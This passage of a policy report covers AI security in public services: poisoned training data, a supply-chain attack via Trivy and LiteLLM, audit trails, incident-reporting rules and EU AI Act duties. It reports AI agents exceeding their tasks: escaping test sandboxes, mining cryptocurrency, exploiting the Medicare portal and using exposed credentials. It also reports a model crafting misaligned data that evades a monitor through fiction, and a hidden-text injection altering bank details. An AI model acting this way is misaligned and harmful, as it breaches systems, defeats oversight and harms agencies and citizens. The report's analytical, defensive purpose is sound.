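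Developers also screen training data with software that looks for harmful content, which works well when the content is openly harmful. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that two classifiers flagged 76% and 96% of examples in a set of bad medical advice, and almost all of a set of risky financial advice. The same classifiers flagged at most 2.25% of examples in sets built around false facts. One way of presenting these false facts made the trained model misaligned and another did not, but neither classifier could distinguish the two.

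An attacker who knows how training data is screened can write data that gets past the screening. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write training data that would make a small research model misaligned. The data had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production, and Claude could test its data against that monitor. Given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

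The researchers call this a deliberately one-sided game, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. An outside attacker would not normally have access to a developer's private monitor, but could practise in the same way against a publicly available classifier that a small supplier uses to screen its fine-tuning data.

### From a security scanner to the European Commission

An attacker who compromises a supplier can reach all of its customers at once, without poisoning any training data. In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a free program that organisations use to scan their software for security flaws. Such scanners usually run where they can reach passwords and access keys. According to Hartman (2026), CERT-EU, the cyber security service for the EU's institutions, confirmed that this compromise led to a breach of the European Commission's web hosting platform.

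The platform hosts websites for many organisations. The Next Web's *Hackers breached the European Commission by poisoning the security tool* reports that the stolen data related to up to 71 of its clients, 42 inside the Commission and at least 29 other EU bodies. Those potentially affected included Frontex, the EU's border agency, and ENISA, its cyber security agency. The group ShinyHunters published about 340 GB of data, including names, email addresses and nearly 52,000 files from outgoing emails. Most of the emails were automated notifications, according to Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026).

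The Commission lost data from websites, and there is no sign that the attackers altered an AI system. But the same campaign spread from Trivy on 19 March to AI software, LiteLLM, on 24 March, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). LiteLLM connects developers' software to hundreds of language models, so it often handles the keys to those models. The malicious versions collected passwords and keys, spread to other machines and installed a way for the attackers to return, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise*.

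The NHS cyber alert *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* reports that PyPI, the registry that distributes LiteLLM, quarantined the package after three hours. LiteLLM has more than 95 million downloads a month, or about 390,000 in an average three hours. Many of those would have been older, clean versions, so the number of victims was probably much lower. A customer who had installed a malicious version could not solve the problem by deleting it, because the attackers might already have the keys.

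Sharing a supplier makes breaches rarer but larger. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance of a breach in a year. If thirty agencies use thirty different suppliers, there is a 45% chance that at least one agency suffers a breach, but usually only one or two will. If they all use the same supplier, the chance is 2%, but a breach affects all thirty. Either way, an average of 0.6 agencies are affected each year. A large supplier may be able to afford better security and reduce the 2%, but it is also a more attractive target. Thirty agencies that lose their systems in the same week will also compete for the same few specialists to repair them.

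### Staff with access

An engineer who maintains a model can alter it without breaking in. Publicly documented cases of staff sabotaging a government's AI model are hard to find, but this is weak evidence that such sabotage is rare, because a malicious change to the training data or weights can look like routine work.

Attackers can also trick honest staff, so a supplier that vets its staff thoroughly can still be compromised. In 2025 the Lazarus Group, a state-aligned hacking group, posed as recruiters and sent software developers coding tasks that tricked them into installing malicious packages. NCSC-IE reports that these packages put the projects that used them at risk of data theft and further compromise.

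AI agents that help to build software also have an insider's access. NCSC-IE describes an agent whose developers reported in 2025 that it had escaped its test environment and started mining cryptocurrency without instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its authorised task in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, so the rate is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. But a supplier that lets agents change its code should review their changes as carefully as those of a new employee.

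The main safeguard against insiders is to require a second person to approve any change to the training data, weights or live software. This would stop most lone saboteurs if the second person actually checks the change, but it slows urgent repairs. A supplier with only three engineers may also struggle to find someone who understands the change and didn't help make it.

### What the defences can establish

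Provenance records show where each piece of data came from, who provided it and when. If a contractor turns out to be dishonest, the supplier can find that person's examples, remove them and retrain the model. The records can't show that an example is harmless, and for text from the public web they may contain little more than an address and a date. Banerjee and Aarne recommend such records, along with secure infrastructure, tests of finished models and monitoring in use, but consider all of these defences significantly underdeveloped.

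A signed model carries a cryptographic signature from its developer, which no longer matches if someone later alters the weights. But a model that was poisoned before it was signed still passes the check. Signatures are also of little use for models that outsiders have modified. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose names show that somebody has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Such a model will fail the original developer's signature check whether or not that person also added a backdoor.

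A component inventory lists every package and model version in a system. It has to include security tools, as the Trivy case shows. An agency with a complete inventory could have quickly checked on 24 March whether it was running one of the two malicious versions of LiteLLM. An agency that always waits a week before installing new versions would have avoided both, but waiting also leaves known flaws unpatched for a week longer.

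Inventories help only if someone has reported the problem. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) found only 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, in the public entries of AVID, a database of weaknesses in AI systems, so an agency learns very little from finding no match there.

The agency can let the assistant retrieve only pages that the agency itself publishes, give each page an owner and require approval for changes. This is probably the cheapest of these defences, and it also prevents many honest errors. However, the assistant then cannot answer a tenant's question about a local charity's hardship fund unless somebody at the council adds that information and keeps it up to date.

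An update can make a model worse, as happened with the eating disorder chatbot Tessa. Tests after every update can catch this. The agency should run the old and new versions on the same cases and look at every answer that changed. It should keep some cases secret from the supplier, who could otherwise train the model to pass them.

Finding a backdoor takes more specialised work, and the results so far are mixed. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit on models that other researchers had trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three sabotaging models and cleared two harmless ones. But nobody had trained the models to hide the sabotage, whereas a backdoor is designed to stay hidden.

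Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 small models by adjusting the models' internal signals while they ran. A published method that doesn't require knowing the trigger worked no better than random adjustments. A method that uses the trigger worked better, but an agency that knew the trigger could simply block the trigger instead.

### What a public body can check for itself

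How much an agency can check depends mainly on whether it holds the model's files or rents the model over the internet. An agency that rents sees only the model's answers, and the supplier may change the model without telling the agency unless the contract requires disclosure.

| Part of the system | What the agency can check | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Whatever the developer publishes about its sources | That the developer kept poisoned text out |
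| Fine-tuning data | Its own examples, and the supplier's if it has access | Any earlier fine-tuning by the developer |
| Retrieved documents | Every page, its owner and its changes | Very little, if it publishes the pages itself |
| Weights | The signature, if it holds the file | That the model was clean when the developer signed it |
| Software packages | Versions, against published warnings | That a new release is clean until someone reports otherwise |
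| Hosting | Its own settings and user accounts | The supplier's staff and internal security |
| Updates | Results on its own test cases | Behaviour that its tests don't trigger |

Many agencies can't yet do even the checks in the middle column. NCSC-IE found that the Irish public bodies it surveyed struggled to find staff with the right skills, and that few had monitoring designed for AI. It would make sense for a central government team to test widely used products once and share the results, so that councils buying the same assistant don't each have to examine its weights. Each council would still have to check its own documents and settings.

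No check in the table rules out a backdoor, so an agency also needs protection that works when a model has one. For large payments, it could have a second model from a different developer score the same claim, and send the claim to an official if the two disagree. A trigger planted in one model would probably not affect the other. This costs more and creates extra work whenever the models disagree for reasons other than tampering. It also fails if both products are built on the same underlying model, which the agency may not find out unless it asks.

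## Discovering, proving and reporting a compromise

If two models disagree about a claim, an official can check the facts to find out which was right. It is much harder to find out whether somebody tampered with the model that was wrong. The official would need to know what each model read, which version was running and what the software did with the answer, and the agency will have this information only if it recorded it at the time.

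Public bodies often first learn of a compromise from someone outside the organisation. The council whose AI agent obeyed hidden text in a tenancy agreement might not learn that the rent had gone to an attacker until the real landlord called to ask for it.

### What the records have to contain

An audit trail is a set of records from which someone can reconstruct what a system did and why. To investigate the rent case, the council would need at least these:

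| Record | What it would show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The uploaded file and the text extracted from it | The white text was in the file and reached the model | Council |
| Retrieved documents, as they stood at the time | Whether an altered page also influenced the agent | Council or supplier |
| Model version, settings and standing instructions | Which system read the text, and under what rules | Supplier and model developer |
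| Tool calls and their results | The agent asked to change the bank details, and the software did so | Supplier |
| Account and permissions used | The agent's account had the right to make the change | Council |
| Human approvals | Who approved the payment and what their screen showed | Council |

An image of the tenancy agreement would not show the white text, so the council has to keep the original file as well as the text that the model received. The approval record should include what the official saw on screen, because it would be unfair to call them careless if they saw only the agent's summary, which left out the new bank account.

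The agent must not be able to edit its own records. The surrounding software should write them to storage that the agent's account can add to but not change. It can also give each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that if someone alters an entry, the codes after it no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every code, so the council should regularly send the latest code to another organisation.

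A complete audit trail also duplicates the most sensitive material the council holds, including medical letters and bank details. That is a reason to restrict access and eventually delete the records, but deleting them too early destroys the evidence. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems, which include many systems for deciding on benefits, to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months.

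### Why proof is harder than with ordinary software

When a conventional program makes a wrong payment, an engineer can usually reproduce the error by entering the same data again, but a language model may give a different answer each time. Suppose the hidden text fools the agent in 5% of runs. If the council repeats the case 20 times, there is a 36% chance that the failure never appears. The council would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

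Even a successful repeat shows only that the text could have caused the payment. A better test is to run the case many times with the suspicious line and many times without it. If the agent changes the bank details in six of 100 runs with the line and in none of 100 without it, the line very probably caused the changes. If the line had no effect, all six changes would occur in the runs that included it only about 1.4% of the time.

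This test works only on the model that made the payment. The supplier may have replaced that model since, and the new version may resist the same text. The council's system would then pass the test even though the landlord still hasn't received the rent. Unless someone has kept the old version, the logs are the only direct evidence left.

An agent's own explanation of why it acted is weak evidence, because the model would write a plausible one from whatever was in its context. The record of tool calls is more reliable because ordinary software writes it.

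The council often won't hold the AI agent's logs. The supplier may run the agent on its own servers, and the model developer may keep requests only briefly or not at all. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the investigation's outcome. A council with no right to the logs has to rely on these companies' account of events.

### The Medicare portal incident

In 2026, Services Australia, which runs the country's welfare payments and its public health insurance scheme, Medicare, had to rely on an outsider's account of an AI system's intrusion into its Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) describes the service, which was not itself an AI system, as a public portal where anyone can download aggregate health figures anonymously.

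In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, where it found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password.

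Reports give two dates for the break-in because of the time difference. It happened at around 4 to 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was late morning on 18 June in San Francisco. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese used 18 June. OpenAI's warning email arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September in Australia, when it was still 9 September in San Francisco. The widely quoted delay of 84 days runs from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email. The actual delay was just under 83 days. Investigators matching two organisations' logs face the same problem, which is a good reason to record every event in a single reference time.

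OpenAI found the Medicare break-in when it reviewed billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. It had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August, but took another 29 days to tell Services Australia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company said it wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

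The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and found the email on the afternoon of Friday 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began testing the reported flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that on the same day the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security agency. It did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, although the email included an offer of a briefing and supporting evidence.

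The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learned of the incident 92 days after the break-in. About 54 days passed before OpenAI had documented what its agent had done, and another 29 before it told Services Australia by email. The last nine passed inside the Australian government, after Services Australia had received the email.

OpenAI's account of what the agent took also changed. According to the email of 10 September, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. On 28 September the company published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the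 apology lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved, along with internal files and aggregate statistics. The agent had also run commands and written files.

The correction matters because an agency that thinks its passwords are safe has no reason to change them. OpenAI and the government both say there is no evidence that the agent reached individual medical records. This is plausible for a portal that publishes aggregate figures, but the mistake about credentials is a reason to be cautious about early statements of "no evidence". Services Australia needed its own server logs to check, and if it had kept them for only 30 days, they would have been deleted almost eight weeks before the email arrived.

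The models had reached three other public bodies. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how one model used login credentials embedded in a public crime map in New South Wales to retrieve settings and logs. In Victoria, agents found an exposed key and used it to download survey totals from a health reporting system. The material they downloaded from the Institute of Health and Welfare appears to have been public. OpenAI told the Victorian health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September and the institute on 24 September, about six weeks after its review had identified the activity.

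These incidents were part of a pattern in 2026. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* reports that in the Hugging Face case, an OpenAI agent escaped an isolated test environment and reached the internet. Anthropic disclosed comparable incidents with its own models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of such cases only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, victims and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

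### What the Australian review found

The government commissioned a rapid review in September. It accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November and published them without the report, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), which cites the Guardian. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) has since published the full report, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. PM&C carried out the review with ASD, Services Australia and other agencies, so some reviewers were examining their own organisations' conduct.

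They still criticised both sides. PM&C found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate", but called the company's later cooperation constructive. OpenAI had already conceded much of this, telling a parliamentary inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

The finding about the government is more useful to other countries. The government's incident procedures were well designed and tested for malicious attacks, but not for identifying and responding to something new. Officials weren't sure whether the incident was new, so they did not consider its wider implications early. The email reported a "security vulnerability" in a statistics website, with no patient data lost, and the security team handled it like any other such tip, by checking the flaw and starting to fix it.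 That routine had no step for calling the Prime Minister's office because a company's AI had broken into a government server by itself.

In 2024 ANAO, the national audit office, found Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only partly effective. ASD (2026) reported that only 35% of government entities said they had passed on at least half of the incidents they observed on their networks in 2024. Requiring AI companies to report incidents to agencies will do little to inform central government if the agencies don't pass those reports on.

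The review recommends that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". This would cover break-ins by agents and misaligned behaviour, where a model pursues its task in ways its developer didn't intend. The review also calls for better information sharing between technical agencies and the National Cyber Security Coordinator. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) stresses that none of this creates a duty or sets a start date. However, Information Age expects the government to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

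In October, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting.

### The reporting clocks

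For the moment, companies largely decide how, when and what to report after their AI breaks out, as Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, put it. Other kinds of compromise have had legal deadlines for years. The main ones for public services are:

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | What starts the clock | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR and UK GDPR | Controller | Data protection regulator, and the people affected if the risk to them is high | Awareness of a personal data breach | 72 hours where feasible; people without undue delay |
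| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Essential and important organisations, including central government bodies | National cyber response team or authority | Awareness of a significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU), since 11 September 2026 | Manufacturer of a digital product | National cyber response team and ENISA | Awareness of an actively exploited flaw or a severe incident | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72; final report 14 days after a fix for a flaw, or a month after notification for an incident |
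| AI Act (EU), high-risk systems | Provider of the system | Market surveillance authority | Awareness of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| AI Act (EU), most powerful general-purpose models | Model developer | EU AI Office | A serious incident | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |
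| NIS Regulations (UK) | Operators of essential services and some digital providers | Their regulator | Awareness of an incident with a significant impact | 72 hours |
| Federal information security rules (US) | Federal agency | The cyber agency CISA, and Congress for major incidents | Identification of the incident; reasonable grounds to consider it major | 1 hour to CISA; 7 days to Congress |
| Frontier AI law, SB 53 (California) | Developer of a frontier model | State Office of Emergency Services | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger |
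| Privacy Act (Australia) | Agencies and larger companies | Information Commissioner and the people affected | Reasonable grounds to believe that a breach is likely to cause serious harm | As soon as practicable; up to 30 days to assess a suspicion |
| Government security rules (Australia) | Federal government bodies | ASD | Discovery of a cyber incident | As soon as possible |
| Critical infrastructure law (Australia) | Operators of critical infrastructure | ASD | Awareness of the incident | 12 hours for a significant effect on availability; otherwise 72 |

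One attack can trigger several reporting deadlines. Suppose an intruder uses a flaw in a commercial product to copy case files from a benefits ministry in the EU. The ministry must warn the cyber authority within 24 hours and the data protection regulator within 72, and the manufacturer must report the flaw within 24 hours. If another company handles the files for the ministry, the GDPR requires that company to tell the ministry without undue delay. The ministry's 72 hours start when it finds out, so if the company is slow to report the breach, it can delay everything that follows.

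Some of these rules are changing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and limiting reports to high-risk breaches. A UK bill introduced the same month would require organisations under the NIS Regulations to give an initial notice within 24 hours. In the US, a 2022 law, CIRCIA, provides for critical infrastructure operators to report incidents within 72 hours, but leaves the details to a rule by CISA.

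### Which rules would have covered the Medicare case

We can test the rules by imagining that the portal belonged to a public body in each of these jurisdictions in turn, with every rule in the table already in force.

The data protection rules probably would not have applied, because they cover only personal data and the agent seems to have reached only statistics and technical files. The credentials may be an exception, because a password linked to a named employee's account can count as personal data. A European agency would have had to investigate this, and would have reached the wrong conclusion if it had relied on the email of 10 September.

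Rules about government networks fit this case better. Australian agencies must report cyber incidents to ASD even if no personal data is involved, and a US federal agency would have had an hour to tell CISA. Under NIS2, the ministry would first have had to decide whether the incident was significant, which broadly means that it caused or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. A break-in at a statistics portal that kept running might not qualify.

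Even where these rules apply, the reporting period starts only when the agency becomes aware of the compromise. Services Australia read the email on a Friday afternoon and confirmed the flaw the following Tuesday, so a 24-hour deadline could have expired on Saturday or Wednesday, depending on whether reading the email or confirming the flaw counted as becoming aware. Such a deadline would not have shortened the 83 days before the email, because an agency can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed.

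The Cyber Resilience Act would have required a report only if the flaw was in a product on the market, and the manufacturer, not OpenAI, would have had to make it. The Act defines an actively exploited flaw as one that a malicious actor has used without the owner's permission. OpenAI's agent had no permission, but it was looking for the price of skin medicines, and OpenAI says it did not intend the break-in. A manufacturer could reasonably argue that there was no malicious actor. If that argument held, the manufacturer would have had to report the break-in only if it was a severe incident affecting the product's security.

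The AI Act's deadlines for high-risk systems would not have applied because the portal wasn't an AI system and OpenAI had not put the experimental model on the market. The separate duty for powerful general-purpose models comes closer to applying because it falls on the developer. But *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the EU code OpenAI had signed set deadlines, but none for events like another OpenAI incident, which involved a German wiki. According to GovAI, California officials said that even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. The Medicare case, in which nobody was hurt, is unlikely to have met it.

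So none of these rules clearly required OpenAI to tell Services Australia what it knew on 12 August. The UK has the same gap. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed mandatory incident reporting among what was missing from British AI regulation. In October, the government had announced plans to change legislation and introduce new incident response, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026).

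If developers had been required to report a compromise within 72 hours of discovering it, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. With a 15-day deadline, as in California, it would have heard by 27 August. Neither deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI had the evidence in its logs but had not looked at it. To shorten that period, a developer has to monitor its agents while they run. OpenAI says it has now added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model goes online in a way it shouldn't.

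A reasonable argument against very short deadlines is that they can make reports less accurate. OpenAI's first account was wrong about the credentials even after four weeks of work, and one written in three days might have been worse. NIS2 addresses this by requiring a brief warning first and the full report later. The Medicare email would have been a good enough warning in August, as long as OpenAI had told the agency to change its passwords anyway.

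Deciding what should count as an incident is harder. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried to get past access controls and failed. A developer that reviews billions of runs could find many failed attempts, and if it reported them all, staff at the receiving agency might overlook the one that succeeded. Reporting only successful break-ins would be easier to manage, but the failed attempt on the institute came shortly before the successful one on the Medicare portal, and someone watching for it could have stopped the agent in time.

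The law must also specify where reports go. A public inbox that staff check once a day is unsuitable. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that the planned Australian procedures would involve both the affected departments and ASD. Someone must then investigate. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about Hugging Face, but GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require an independent external investigation. Without one, an agency that receives a prompt report may still be relying on the developer's interpretation of its own logs.

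## Security duties in law and in contracts

The law also requires the parties to secure their systems before anything goes wrong, and whoever investigates a failure will want to know whether they did. These are the main duties:

| Party | Rule | What the party has to do | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying body | GDPR and UK GDPR, Article 32 | Protect personal data to a level that suits the risk | Yes |
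| Deploying body | NIS2 Directive (EU) | Manage risks to its networks, including risks from suppliers | Yes, through national laws |
| Deploying body | AI Act (EU), Article 26 | Oversee and monitor high-risk systems, and keep logs | From 2 December 2027 |
| Deploying body | Federal information security law (US) | Protect systems in proportion to the possible harm | Yes |
| Deploying body | Government security policies (UK and Australia) | Meet a list of security outcomes or measures | Yes, as policy |
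| Supplier | GDPR and UK GDPR, Article 32 | Protect the personal data it handles for the agency | Yes |
| Supplier | AI Act, Article 15 | Make high-risk systems accurate, robust and secure | From 2 December 2027 |
| Supplier | Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Sell products without known exploitable flaws, and update them | From 11 December 2027 |
| Model developer | AI Act, Article 55 | Reduce the risks of the most capable models, and protect the models from theft | Since August 2025 |

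### What agencies have to secure

Article 32 of the GDPR applies to any system that handles personal data, including the council's rent agent, though it doesn't mention AI. It requires security measures that match the risk, such as encryption and regular tests of whether the protection works. It protects the people whose data is held more than it protects public money. If a hijacked agent invents taxpayers and sends them refunds, the authority could lose millions without a breach of any real person's data.

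NIS2 protects networks and requires organisations to manage the security of their supply chains. It covers central government, and regional bodies if a disruption could have serious effects, but each member state decides whether to include local councils. A council outside NIS2 still has to comply with Article 32 of the GDPR.

Article 32 applies in the UK in nearly the same words. Central government departments also have independent reviewers check important systems against the National Cyber Security Centre's assessment framework, under a scheme called GovAssure. GovAssure is policy rather than statute, so a department that does badly has to explain itself within government and to auditors, but not normally to a court.

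US law makes the head of each federal agency responsible for the security of its systems, including those a contractor runs. Agencies choose security controls from a NIST catalogue, and a senior official has to authorise each system before it goes live. The law doesn't generally bind states and counties, which run many benefit programmes under their own rules.

Most Australian federal bodies have to follow the government's Protective Security Policy Framework, which requires eight basic measures recommended by the Australian Signals Directorate, such as patching software quickly and restricting administrators' access. None of the eight deals specifically with prompt injection or poisoned data. The Privacy Act also requires reasonable steps to protect personal information. The state bodies that OpenAI's models reached in New South Wales and Victoria, which handle crime statistics and health,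 come under state rules instead.

Article 26 of the AI Act will require an agency that uses a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions, give trained people the authority to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. Until the article applies, a council that deletes its AI agent's logs after a week does not breach the AI Act, though it may breach other rules or its own policy.

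### Which AI Act duties apply today

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI for access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

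The law gives missing standards and late national authorities as the reasons. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

Many public systems will have until after December 2027 to comply. If a ministry starts using an eligibility model in November 2027, it and its supplier have until 2 August 2030, as long as nobody significantly changes the design. Another ministry could install the same unchanged model in 2029 and have the same deadline, because it depends on when the first unit came onto the market. This is still stricter than the rule for companies, whose unchanged systems never have to comply. The extra time gives suppliers a reason to describe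 a new language model as a minor update, or to put off a security improvement that would change the design.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the postponement from the opposite position. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU delayed the requirements without fixing this. Because of the postponement, an agency buying a system today can't assume that its supplier already has to meet Article 15.

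Some public systems will stay outside the high-risk rules even after 2027. The rules cover AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. But they exclude biometric checks whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, so they won't cover a selfie check like the one thieves got past on gov.br. They usually won't cover an assistant that only answers questions either. A model that flags suspected fraud is harder to classify, because its status depends on how closely the flag is tied to the benefit decision.

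The AI Act's bans on certain uses of AI already apply, as do its duties for model developers. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have also had to tell people that they are talking to a machine (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). A tenant therefore has a right to know that an AI system is answering her questions, but the Act doesn't yet require anyone to make that system hard to hijack.

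### What suppliers will have to build

Article 15 will require providers of high-risk systems to make them resistant to outsiders who try to change their behaviour. It lists attacks that providers must address where appropriate, including poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Providers of systems that keep learning must also limit feedback loops. This could help when a benefits agency misses frauds, records them as honest claims and then trains its system on those records.

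The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices in general. Manufacturers will have to fix security flaws for as long as they support a product, normally at least five years, and keep an inventory of its components. The Act covers an identity app installed on a phone, along with the remote service the manufacturer built to make it work, but probably not an assistant that people can only reach through a website.

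A high-risk product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the cyber security part of Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers it. It must still meet the article's accuracy and robustness requirements separately. Prompt injection could fall under cyber security or under accuracy and robustness, since an attacker causes it but it works because the model mishandles its input. A buyer should therefore ask which tests the supplier has run instead of relying on the declaration.

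A public authority is itself a provider under the AI Act if it develops a system and puts it into service under its own name (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If Ukraine's ministry were in the EU and used its self-built agent to decide on benefits, it would have the provider's duties as well as the deployer's. A council that sets up a general-purpose assistant to assess rent claims could be in the same position. Article 25 will require the companies that supplied the components to give the new provider the information and technical access it needs, and the 2026 amendments added fines for refusing.

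### The most capable models and the research exemption

Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The developer must test the model against attacks, assess and reduce the risks, and protect both the model and the buildings and machines that house it. A thief who copied the weights could use the model without its safeguards against any agency, so protecting the model helps even agencies that never bought it. Article 55 does much less for an agency whose assistant follows an instruction hidden in an email, because that agency is using the model as the developer supplied it.

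These duties began in August 2025, but Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* points out that the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026. It had a case almost immediately, because in July OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had broken into three companies. At the end of July, Commission officials told reporters that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Foo (2026).

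*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Commission sent both companies formal requests for information in October because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. In a second round, it asked how many incidents there had been, how many had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. Both had answered by 24 November, but a Commission spokesman declined to publish the number of incidents, according to the Taiwanese news report *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026).

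The Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January, according to Bloomberg's sources cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It has officially confirmed only that it is assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies, and it has not found either company in breach. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

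The companies' best defence may be that the Act didn't apply. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service, but not "testing in real world conditions". Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, argues that the Act clearly doesn't cover development and testing. According to 黃, an unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act inside a test environment, but could once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU.

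The Commission has also told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. This is hard to argue, because the Act defines that phrase as supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, and a test inside a company's own laboratory doesn't obviously fit. It is also hard to call an escape real-world testing, which the Act defines as testing outside the laboratory to gather data, because both companies had meant the models to stay contained, or at least believed that they were.

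Bloomberg's sources describe another option that looks more promising, which is to treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment. Both companies already sell models in the EU and must assess the risk that those models escape control, so how they contain similar models in tests is relevant evidence. They could still reply that the duty covers only the models they released.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach does not give companies legal certainty. Lagodinsky would change the law if the exemption is as broad as Scannell thinks. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, thinks the current text can't create "a regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that has left its test environment.

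The model that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was also experimental. On the broad reading of the exemption, such a model could break into an EU ministry's systems without its developer having breached any security duty in the AI Act, though laws against hacking might still apply.

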